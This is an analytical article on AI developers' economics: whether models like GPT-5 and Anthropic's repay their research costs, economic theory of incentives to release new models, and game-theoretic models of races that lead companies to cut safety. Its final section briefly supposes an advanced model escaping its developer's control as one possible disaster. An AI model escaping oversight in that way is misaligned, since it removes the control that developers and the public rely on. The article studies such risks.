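The 2023 model makes a profit of $100 million and the 2024 model makes a profit of $1 billion. The company still reports growing losses, because each year it collects revenue from a small model while paying to train a much larger one. Amodei compared this to founding a new and more expensive company every year while the previous one makes money.

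If each model brings in *r* times its cost the following year and training costs grow *g*-fold a year, the company's annual profit is (*r* − *g*) times what it spent on training the year before. With *r* = 2 and *g* = 10, it loses eight times that amount. If costs grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would make a profit of half that amount.

Amodei expects growth in training costs to slow eventually, leaving a large and very profitable business. He also described a worse outcome, in which models stop improving and the company has paid for one that earns too little, which could wipe out all its earlier profits. If the $10 billion model brought in only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the company would lose $8 billion on it, about seven times the combined profit of the first two models.

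Collison suggested that models were earning back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei would not confirm a figure but said the business looked "very viable" when judged model by model.

### What the example takes for granted

Amodei left out the cost of inference to keep the example simple, but including it can change the result. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. At that rate, the first model's $200 million of revenue would leave about $80 million, less than the model cost to train. A model that brings in twice its training cost makes a profit only if its gross margin is above 50%.

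In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a newer example that included inference. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses $7 billion that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that both examples also require customers to keep paying much more for each new generation. Amodei's evidence is that drug companies often tell him a model that works like a smart doctoral student is worth about ten times as much as one that works like a smart undergraduate. Sales conversations are weak evidence, but Anthropic's revenue did grow 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

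Dubach adds that an open-weight model might match an expensive new one within six months. A model that costs $10 billion to train and brings in $20 billion over a year needs six months to earn that cost back, even if inference is free. With a gross margin of 75%, it needs eight months. A rival that arrives after six months and forces prices down would make the model lose money overall.

### The case of GPT-5

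In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) checked Amodei's argument against OpenAI's finances. The study, by Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View, came out in January, and they revised it in March with new information from people familiar with the matter. OpenAI does not publish revenue for individual models, so they counted all its revenue from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 and the similar GPT-5.1 were its main models.

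OpenAI's revenue was just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion in December. An average of about $1.5 billion a month gives revenue of $6 billion for the four months. Sevilla and colleagues based their estimate of inference costs on a press report that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%. With revenue of $13.1 billion, that margin implies inference costs of $8.8 billion for the year, of which they assigned about $4 billion to GPT-5's period.

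| August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff not working on research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

These rounded figures leave a small profit, but the study's central estimate is a loss of about 5% of revenue, with a 90% range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion for the period, under an old investment deal. Sevilla and colleagues left this payment out because it depends on OpenAI's history with Microsoft rather than on the economics of AI models.

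These costs exclude research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. They counted only the about $5 billion spent between o3's release in April and GPT-5's launch in August toward GPT-5's cost.

The break-even time is the development cost divided by the gross profit per month. OpenAI made $2 billion of gross profit, or $0.5 billion a month, in the four months between releasing GPT-5 and replacing it. At that rate, it would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion development cost.

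Even under more favourable assumptions, GPT-5 would not have earned back its research cost before it was replaced. OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year, and if gross profit had kept growing at that pace, the model would have taken about eight months to break even. With no growth and a gross margin of 45%, the top of the study's range, it would have taken a little over seven months. If revenue also has to cover staff, marketing and administration, almost nothing is left to repay the research, and GPT-5 never breaks even.

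Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI responded with GPT-5.2. Sevilla and colleagues checked whether counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same product would change their conclusion. GPT-5.2 brought in another $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, for a combined total of $4 billion. But OpenAI probably did at least two more months of research for it, which raises the combined development cost to more than $7 billion. At about $0.7 billion of gross profit a month, the remaining $3 billion would have taken over four more months to earn, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March.

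### Which research belongs to which model?

The $5 billion figure could be much too low or much too high. OpenAI learned how to train reasoning models by building o1 and o3, so part of their cost arguably belongs to GPT-5. The study's count also stops in August, so it leaves out the later work on GPT-5.1. But some of the research done before August will help with GPT-6, and o3 earned revenue of its own. Failed experiments are hard to assign to any one model, although a company needs them to find the methods that work.

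The answer depends heavily on these choices. If the only cost counted is GPT-5's final training run, at, say, $500 million, the model earned it back in a month. If the cost includes all of OpenAI's research for 2025, earning it back would take two and a half years.

Comparing one year's spending with the next year's revenue, as Amodei does, avoids having to divide research costs between models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI's gross profit of about $4.3 billion in 2025 did not cover that compute, let alone the researchers' pay. The finding that the company's models were not repaying their cost in 2025 therefore does not depend on the starting point Sevilla and colleagues chose.

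### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI has not published its audited accounts for 2025, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and about half of its spending went to Microsoft.

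If research cost $15 billion, as Sevilla and colleagues estimate, OpenAI's other costs were about $19 billion, and it would have made an operating loss of about $6 billion even without doing any research. Microsoft's share of revenue may account for nearly half of that loss.

Free users account for much of OpenAI's spending on inference. In 2025 the company spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying customers and about $4 billion on inference for free users, according to press reports that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Counting only paying customers, its gross margin was about 66%, twice the reported figure, which includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI has to pay for the chips that serve free users even if it regards the free service as advertising.

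### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 look very different. Kahn reports revenue, the cost of serving customers, and $9.7 billion of research and development spending, which he describes as computing and infrastructure. But by Sacra's figures, all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost only $8.9 billion in those six months, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay as well as compute.

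| January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion |
| Gross profit | $13.9 billion |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion |
| Everything else (the remainder) | $4.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |

The calculation used for GPT-5 gives a much shorter break-even time for Anthropic. At the average rate for the half-year, four months of research cost Anthropic about $6.5 billion. Its gross profit averaged $2.3 billion a month, enough to cover that in less than three months. A typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of spending in about the same time, so Anthropic's models appear to have earned back their cost before they were replaced, though not years before.

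Amodei's method of comparing one year with the next gives an even better result. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent about $7 billion in 2025 on everything except inference. Its gross profit in the first six months of 2026 was twice that.

Most of the difference between the two companies comes from gross margin. OpenAI kept about a third of its revenue after paying for inference during GPT-5's period. If it had kept 85%, it would have made $5.1 billion of gross profit in those four months and recovered the $5 billion. Anthropic's own margin was only about 12% a year earlier. Kahn reports that its cost of serving customers rose 135% over the year, which puts the cost in the first half of 2025 at about $1 billion, against revenue of $1.16 billion.

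A margin that rose this quickly could also fall. If Anthropic had sold the same number of tokens at half the price in early 2026, its gross profit would have been $5.7 billion instead of $13.9 billion, and the break-even time would have been nearly seven months. The 85% margin may also be slightly overstated. Sevilla and colleagues believe that OpenAI recorded the cost of serving free users as marketing in early 2025, and if Anthropic does the same, its true cost of inference is higher than $2.4 billion.

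### From profit back to loss

Anthropic's operating result switched between profit and loss twice in 2026. The table's first-quarter figures for compute and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
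| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss, according to Rijo. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than its long-term ones. It also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, though it paid no cash for this during the quarter. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

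The expensive compute matters more to whether models pay for themselves, because it made up half of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity. She also reports that lower prices on new models and customer discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is less than 4% of revenue, so price cuts had not yet reduced the margin much.

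Anthropic prefers an adjusted measure that leaves out donations and the shares it gives to employees. By that measure, its profit margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it costs the other shareholders part of their stake in the company.

About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, so the loss is little evidence of whether its models earn back their cost. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. It becomes more valuable as the company does, and the borrower records the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors by October and still had $131 billion.

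### Do the accounts support Amodei?

Anthropic's accounts support his main claim and are more favourable than his example, in which the company's losses grow until training costs level off. Anthropic's operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its spending was still rising fast, but its revenue rose faster.

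OpenAI's 2025 figures do not support his claim. Its models made a gross profit, but too little to cover the cost of the research behind them unless only a small part of that research is counted. OpenAI may have done better since, as Anthropic did, but it has not released comparable accounts for 2026.

The evidence supporting Amodei therefore comes from three quarters at one company during an extraordinary boom in demand. Neither company publishes accounts for individual models, so one very successful model could be making up for several that lost money.

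### Is research an investment or a running cost?

If research is an investment, like a factory that its owner pays for once and uses for years, a developer that loses money because of heavy research spending may still have a healthy business. If research is a running cost, like the rent a shop must keep paying to stay open, the developer has to cover it out of every year's revenue, and a profit that leaves it out means very little.

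In his 2025 newsletter *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, Zitron objects to calling inference profitable while leaving out the costs of training, staff, research and marketing. He calculates that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even without the cost of training. Sevilla and colleagues find that OpenAI roughly broke even that year if research costs and pay in shares are excluded. Both calculations rely on figures reported by The Information, so the difference probably comes from which costs they exclude.

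Patel argued to Amodei that research should be treated as a running cost. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. Dubach similarly describes AI companies as having to keep releasing more powerful and expensive models, since cheap open-weight alternatives would otherwise catch up.

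Defenders of the industry reply that a developer could stop training and live on its gross profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit exceeded its non-research costs by $9 billion. The value of this option depends on how quickly customers would leave once training stopped.

Suppose a company makes $100 million of gross profit a month, spends $80 million of it on research and has no other costs. If it continues the research, it keeps $20 million a month. If it stops, it keeps the full $100 million in the first month, but its gross profit then starts to shrink. If gross profit halves every three months, the company collects about $430 million in total, which it would have earned in less than two years by continuing. Research is then close to a running cost. If gross profit halves every two years instead, the company collects about $3.5 billion, which would take more than 14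 years to earn by continuing. It can then treat research as an investment and stop when it likes.

A single company's customers would probably leave at closer to the faster rate, though perhaps not as fast as Patel suggests. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and Anthropic's revenue held up in the summer of 2026 when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Customers would have less reason to leave if rivals also stopped improving their models.

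Amodei told Patel that a developer that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. His February example describes a company that never stops doing research and still makes a profit. Each year it spends $100 billion on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, who pay it $150 billion. That leaves a profit of $50 billion.

The profit in this example depends on forecasting demand correctly, because the company has to order its compute in advance. If serving customers takes only $30 billion of compute, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion. It can use the spare chips for research, but it still has to pay for them.

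Patel doubted that such profits could last. He argued that a developer can charge a high margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it would have to keep making progress forever. Amodei answered that competition among only a few firms does not always drive profits to zero. Cloud computing has three or four large suppliers, which make moderate profits because a newcomer would need enormous amounts of money and expertise to challenge them. He expects AI to be similar, but with models that differ more than cloud services do.

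Open-weight models weaken the comparison with cloud computing, because a newcomer can download one and start selling access to it within hours, which it could not do with a competitor's data centres. Amodei's argument works only if the leading developers stay far enough ahead of these models, or offer enough other things that customers want.

The sceptics would have to show that even a successful company must spend all its gross profit on research to keep its customers. OpenAI's research used up its gross profit in 2025, but Anthropic's took about 70% in the first half of 2026. Zitron went further in 2025, arguing that AI companies could not become profitable without massive price increases. Anthropic's margin has since risen sharply, even though it cut prices.

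Amodei's side would have to show that margins like Anthropic's last once rivals offer equally good models, and that research spending does not grow to consume them. That depends on how much of the $9.7 billion Anthropic needed to keep pace with rivals and how much it spent trying to get ahead. No developer publishes that split, and the amount needed to keep pace rises whenever a rival spends more.

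## How does the price gap between new and old models affect the decision to release another?

A company can earn back what it spent on a new model and still end up with less money than if it hadn't developed it, because many of the new model's customers would otherwise have paid for the old one. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm makes if it invests in research minus the profit it makes if it does not. For an AI developer, this difference depends on how much more customers will pay for the new model than for the old one, and on how much of its current profit the developer would lose by waiting.

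### A seller without rivals

A hypothetical company illustrates the two amounts. It sells the only AI model on the market. Its 100 customers pay $5 each and cost $2 each to serve, so its profit is $300. It could spend $200 to develop a better model that sells for $10 and costs $5 per customer to serve. If it did, 70 customers would move to the new model and 30 would stay with the old one.

The new model would bring in $350 (70 × $5) and the old one $90 (30 × $3), for a total of $440, only $140 more than before. That does not cover the $200, so the company waits. If it treated the new model as a separate company, as Amodei suggests, it would record a profit of $150, even though the 70 customers who moved were already bringing in $210.

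Economists call this loss the replacement effect. The idea comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which studied inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. A monopolist that makes a profit of *P* now and would make *P′* with the invention gains only *P′* − *P*. Arrow compared this with an inventor who licenses the method to a competitive industry and has no earlier profit to lose. If the invention cuts costs so much that the old method no longer limits the price, the inventor earns all of *P′*. If the cut is smaller, the inventor can charge producers no more than the method saves them, but still earns more than the monopolist gains, because the monopolist charges a higher price, sells fewer units and so saves less.

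In the example, a newcomer would have no old model of its own to replace, but it would have to compete with the existing seller's. Suppose the existing seller cut its price to $3 and customers would still pay $5 more for the better model. The newcomer could charge $8 and make $3 from each of 70 customers, or $210. That just covers the development cost, so the newcomer would build the model even though the existing seller would prefer not to.

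Arrow's model assumes a monopolist that other inventors cannot challenge. Arrow described a temporary monopoly that others can challenge with their own innovations as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". By that standard, no frontier AI developer is a monopolist. The $140 gain applies only to a developer that expects nobody else to release a better model soon.

### When a rival would release first

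If the existing seller waits and the newcomer releases, the seller keeps 30 customers at $3 each and makes $30. If it releases first and this keeps the newcomer out, it makes $440. Releasing is now worth $410 more than waiting, so the seller builds the new model. After paying for development it has $240, less than the $300 it would have made if nobody had released, but far more than the $30 from waiting.

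Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. In their model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win a patent, so the contest works like an auction. The newcomer would bid up to $210 and the existing seller up to $410. The $200 difference is the profit that competition would destroy, since one company selling both models makes $440 and two companies selling one each together make $240.

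Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the newcomer could sell its patent. In the example, both companies would gain if the newcomer developed the model and sold the exclusive rights to the existing seller for, say, $300. Whichever company was better at research would then do it, and neither would have to innovate first as a defence. This objection matters less for frontier AI, because developers do not normally sell a competitor exclusive rights to their best model.

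The lack of a patent matters more, because releasing a model does not stop a rival from releasing an equally good one. Gilbert notes that a rival may stay out anyway, since competition between two identical products could drive the price down to cost and leave the rival unable to recover its research spending. But this deters only a rival that sees the first product before spending the money. AI developers spend for months before a release, so a close rival has probably paid for most of its own model by then and has little reason to hold it back.

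Innovating first is therefore worth less in AI than in the auction model. Suppose the seller's release keeps the rival away for only half of the period, after which the seller earns no more than if it had waited. The release is then worth half of $410, or $205, which barely covers the development cost.

### How likely does the rival have to be?

In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum objected that spending more on research makes a discovery more likely but does not guarantee it. An existing seller keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger with no existing profit to lose. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concludes that the existing seller invests less than the challenger and wins the patent "less often than not".

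Gilbert points out that this result holds when the new product is so good that the old one no longer limits its price, but only for some smaller improvements. When the old product remains a close substitute, the existing seller may invest more than twice as much as the challenger.

A simplified version of the example, where only the rival's success is uncertain, shows why both results are possible. If the rival releases with probability *q*, a seller that waits can expect $300 − $270*q*, so the gain from releasing is $140 + $270*q*. At a probability of 10%, the gain is $167, which is less than the $200 cost, so the seller waits. Above about 22%, the gain exceeds the cost and the seller builds. Above about 26%, the seller's gain also exceeds the newcomer's $210.

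Releasing another model can therefore make sense even if a developer is not sure that a rival is coming. Because companies keep their training runs secret, any leading developer would struggle to put the chance of a better rival model below one in four for long.

### When old models become cheap

Now suppose many hosts start selling an open-weight model as good as the old one, and competition pushes its price down to the $2 it costs to serve. If customers will still pay only $5 more for the new model, it sells for $7 and earns a profit of $2 from each of 70 customers, or $140. The old model earns no profit whether or not the new one is released, so the gain from releasing it is again $140.

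The gain is the same because it equals the number of customers who move times the difference between the extra price each pays and the extra cost of serving each, or 70 × ($5 − $3). The old model's own price does not appear in this formula.

| Who decides | Profit without releasing | Profit with release | Gain | Builds for $200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only seller, no rival expected | $300 | $440 | $140 | No |
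| Newcomer facing the old model's seller | $0 | $210 | $210 | Yes |
| Old model's seller, rival certain to release | $30 | $440 | $410 | Yes |
| Any seller, old model sold at cost | $0 | $140 | $140 | No |

Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, report a general version of this result from a 1998 paper by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey. A secure monopolist gains as much from adding a better product as a firm that faces perfect competition from the old product, and a newcomer that faces a monopolist gains more than either. Gilbert says the 1998 paper instead shows that the monopolist can gain more than a new competitor. But Moresi and Schwartz also prove themselves that the first two gains are equal in markets like the one in the example, where every customer buys one of the two products.

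Cheap old models do change how a seller funds development and how much profit it has to protect. The seller that made $300 from its old model could pay for development out of its profits, while one that makes nothing has to find investors. The threat of a rival raised the value of releasing to $410 when the old model earned $300, but it adds nothing when the old model earns nothing, and releasing first is then worth at most $140.

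This goes against the common argument, made by Dubach among others, that cheap open-weight models force developers to keep releasing better ones. In the example, cheap models prevent the seller from relying on income from the old model, but they do not make the new one more profitable. The seller would build the new model if customers paid at least $5.86 more for it. If the cheap models also improved, so that customers paid only $4 more, the gain would fall to $70.

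### Competitors of equal strength

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains how competition can increase innovation among firms with equally good technology. In the paper's model, two such firms may avoid competing hard on price, but once one moves ahead, the other makes no profit. Stronger competition lowers the firms' profits while they are level but doesn't change the leader's profit, so getting ahead becomes more attractive.

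Suppose two companies sell the old model to 50 customers each. If one releases the new model, the other cuts the old model's price to $2. The first company then sells the new model for $7 and makes $140. What it gains depends on how hard the two were competing before:

| Old model's price before the release | Each company's profit | Gain from moving ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $150 | −$10 |
| $3 | $50 | $90 |
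| $2 | $0 | $140 |

If development cost $100, only companies already selling at cost would want to build a new model. The gain differs from the monopolist's because here the release itself starts the price war, so a company that was making $150 from its share of the market would lose that profit.

Competition has the opposite effect on a company that is behind. Suppose a follower develops its own copy of the old model. If the existing seller keeps its price at $5 and they share the market, the follower makes $150. If they compete the price down to $2, the follower makes nothing, so it has no reason to catch up. AI companies that are behind may still try to catch up, because matching an older model costs a small fraction of what the first developer paid.

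Because the two effects work against each other, Aghion and colleagues expected innovation to rise with competition up to a point and then fall. They found this pattern in data on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales. Industries whose firms had similar technology innovated more at every level of competition.

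Innovation can also reduce competition by giving the winners a lead. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied changes in competition that had outside causes, namely privatisations, the European single market and the decisions of Britain's competition authority. They still found that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition. Their evidence comes from industries such as steel, cars and brewing, and AI developers' profits change too much from quarter to quarter to tell which side of the peak they are on. But the leading developers sell models of similar ability, and under the theory, competition between such similar firms should encourage releases.

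A large enough lead may slow the release of new models. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies contests in which past research brings a firm closer to success. Firms compete hard when they are level, but one that falls far behind may give up, leaving the leader to carry on as if it had no rival. Gilbert also describes later simulations with the opposite result, in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and the follower spends more to catch up.

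### What a company can do with its older models

Keeping the old model on sale makes a release more attractive. In the first version of the example, it adds $90 from the 30 customers who do not want the new model. A company that sells both models can also set their prices together. *Product Innovation Incentives* (Chen and Schwartz, 2010) shows that this can give a monopolist more to gain from a new product than a competitor would have, if customers differ in which of the two products they prefer. The company can keep the old model's price high to move more customers to the new one, which is another possible reason why developers rarely cut the prices of models they have replaced.

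Serving two models can also cost more than serving one. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) shows that such costs can let a newcomer outbid a monopolist even when research is certain to succeed. In the example, if keeping the old model available added more than $90 in costs, the seller would do better to withdraw it.

Whether retiring the old model encourages a release depends on where its customers go. If all 30 leave, the seller makes $350 and the gain from releasing shrinks to $50. If all 30 pay $10 for the new model, the seller makes $500 and the gain is $200, just enough to cover development. Withdrawing the old model raises profit if more than 18 of the 30 move to the new one. They are less likely to do so when they can switch to a rival or to an open-weight model of similar quality.

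Cutting the old model's price usually discourages a release. Suppose the seller charges $4 for the old model and $10 for the new one, and this wider gap leaves only 50 customers willing to buy the new one. The seller then makes $350, a gain of $50 instead of $140. If it also lowers the new model's price to $9, 70 customers switch to the new model, as before, but the seller makes only $340. The example is too simple here because it fixes the number of customers at 100. In practice, a lower price can greatly increase use, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and if use grows enough, the cut can pay for itself.

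A high price for the newest model can make it worth developing even if few customers buy it. If 35 customers would pay $14, the seller makes $315 from them and $195 from the 65 who stay with the old model. The $210 gain is enough to justify building the new model. Anthropic and OpenAI may have reasoned this way when they added Fable and Astra above their existing ranges, since customers unwilling to pay more could stay with a cheaper model. But a high price also attracts rivals. With the old model at $3, a newcomer could charge these 35 customers $12 and make $245, compared with $210 before.

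Many new models are priced below the ones they replace, as GPT-5 was, so their makers cannot count on a higher price. They can still gain from lower serving costs, which is the case Arrow studied. If a new model cuts the cost of the same work from $2 to $1 per unit and the price stays at $5, the seller gains $100 on 100 units. If competition forces the seller to pass on the whole saving, it gains nothing, but it would lose money or customers if its rivals cut their costs and it did not.

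The price gap also affects the decision to develop a model more than the decision to release a finished one. Once the seller in the example has spent the $200 on development, it cannot get the money back, so it would release the model to gain $140 even without a rival. It has to decide whether to develop the model months earlier, when it can only guess what customers will pay and what its rivals will do. The newcomer would make just $10 after development costs, but the threat of its release is enough to make the existing seller spend $200.

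## When does a race lead companies to take risks that none of them wants?

Companies can take a risk that none of them wants if releasing early wins customers from rivals but everyone shares the danger. The same can happen if they would all rather wait but do not trust one another to wait. In the earlier pricing examples, a rival's release could cost the existing seller only money. An advanced model might also cause a disaster, for example by escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Such a disaster could ruin every company, whichever one released the model.

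### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each trained a powerful new model, and each can release it now or first spend six months making it safer. The company that leads the market makes $10 billion and the other makes nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of leading. A company that releases early while its rival waits has an 80% chance. An early release by either company creates a risk of disaster, which costs each of them *L* on average.

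The table gives one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

| Danger | Company's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (*L* = 1) | Wait | 5 | 1 |
| Mild (*L* = 1) | Release early | 7 | 4 |
| Severe (*L* = 4) | Wait | 5 | −2 |
| Severe (*L* = 4) | Release early | 4 | 1 |

If the danger is mild, the company makes more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so the two face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both release early and make $4 billion each, although each would have made $5 billion if both had waited.

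If the danger is severe, a company that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since it makes $5 billion by waiting and only $4 billion by releasing early. But if it expects its rival to release early, it should do the same, since it then makes $1 billion instead of losing $2 billion. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave.

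The game changes type at *L* = 3 because releasing early against a waiting rival raises the chance of leading by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the same rule for two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most kinds of work. If the winner gets *A*, the loser gets *B* and a careful country beats a hasty one with probability *x*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds the shared loss.

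The two games call for different policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that breaks a promise to wait gains $2 billion if its rival keeps the promise, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than that. In the stag hunt, neither company gains by breaking the promise, but each has to believe that the other will keep it. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, it should wait when *p* × *L* is more than 3, which means being over 75% sure when *L* is 4 and over 50% sure when *L* is 6. Inspections that show each company what the other is doing could therefore be enough in a stag hunt.

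Public statements by the heads of AI companies do not show which game the companies are in. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). These answers fit both games, because in each one companies do better if all of them wait than if none does. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether either company would keep going if it knew the others had stopped.

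The example assumes that one early release creates all of the danger. If each release instead added its own expected loss of $4 billion, trust would matter much less, because a company would do better to wait even if its rival released early. It would lose $2 billion by waiting and $3 billion by releasing early too.

Companies also compete again with each new generation of models, so if one breaks an agreement, its rival can punish it by racing from then on. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat can keep both sides careful if they expect many more rounds and earn enough from careful development in the meantime. The threat stops working if one side may well build AGI in the next round and end the competition.

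### How far will competitors cut safety?

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
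- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, from 0 to 1, measures the enmity between teams.

A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.9 scores −0.1. It loses to a less capable team that takes a 50% risk of disaster, because that team's capability of 0.6 and safety level of 0.5 give it a score of 0.1.

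Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

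Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Greater enmity (*e*) also raises the danger because each team then has more to lose if a rival wins. When *e* = 0, teams do not care who wins and have no reason to cut safety. A larger *μ* gives skill more weight, which makes the race safer because a team gains less by cutting safety.

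The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

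Later models also give conflicting results on how the number of competitors affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that firms in a more crowded market spend a larger share of their resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The theoretical case for limiting the number of developers is therefore uncertain.

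### Why can knowing more about rivals raise the risk?

Teams that know one another's capabilities can see when a small cut in safety would decide the race. Suppose the best team leads the second by 0.3 in capability and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with a level just below 0.5. Its payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) if the leader won, so it would cut its safety and overtake.

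To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6. The second team could then win only by lowering its safety below 0.3, which would be worth no more to it than the 0.3 it gets if the leader wins. The leader still wins, but with a 40% risk of disaster. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, and can choose complete safety only if its lead is at least *e*.

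Knowing rivals' capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the second effect is usually stronger, so a race is usually safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each competitor knows only its own. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme version of this, in which the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Competition for customers who can buy from several AI companies is not such a race, but competition to reach AGI first might be.

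When a race goes on for years, a company can also use information about its rival to respond to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. The companies can agree to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if either breaks the agreement.

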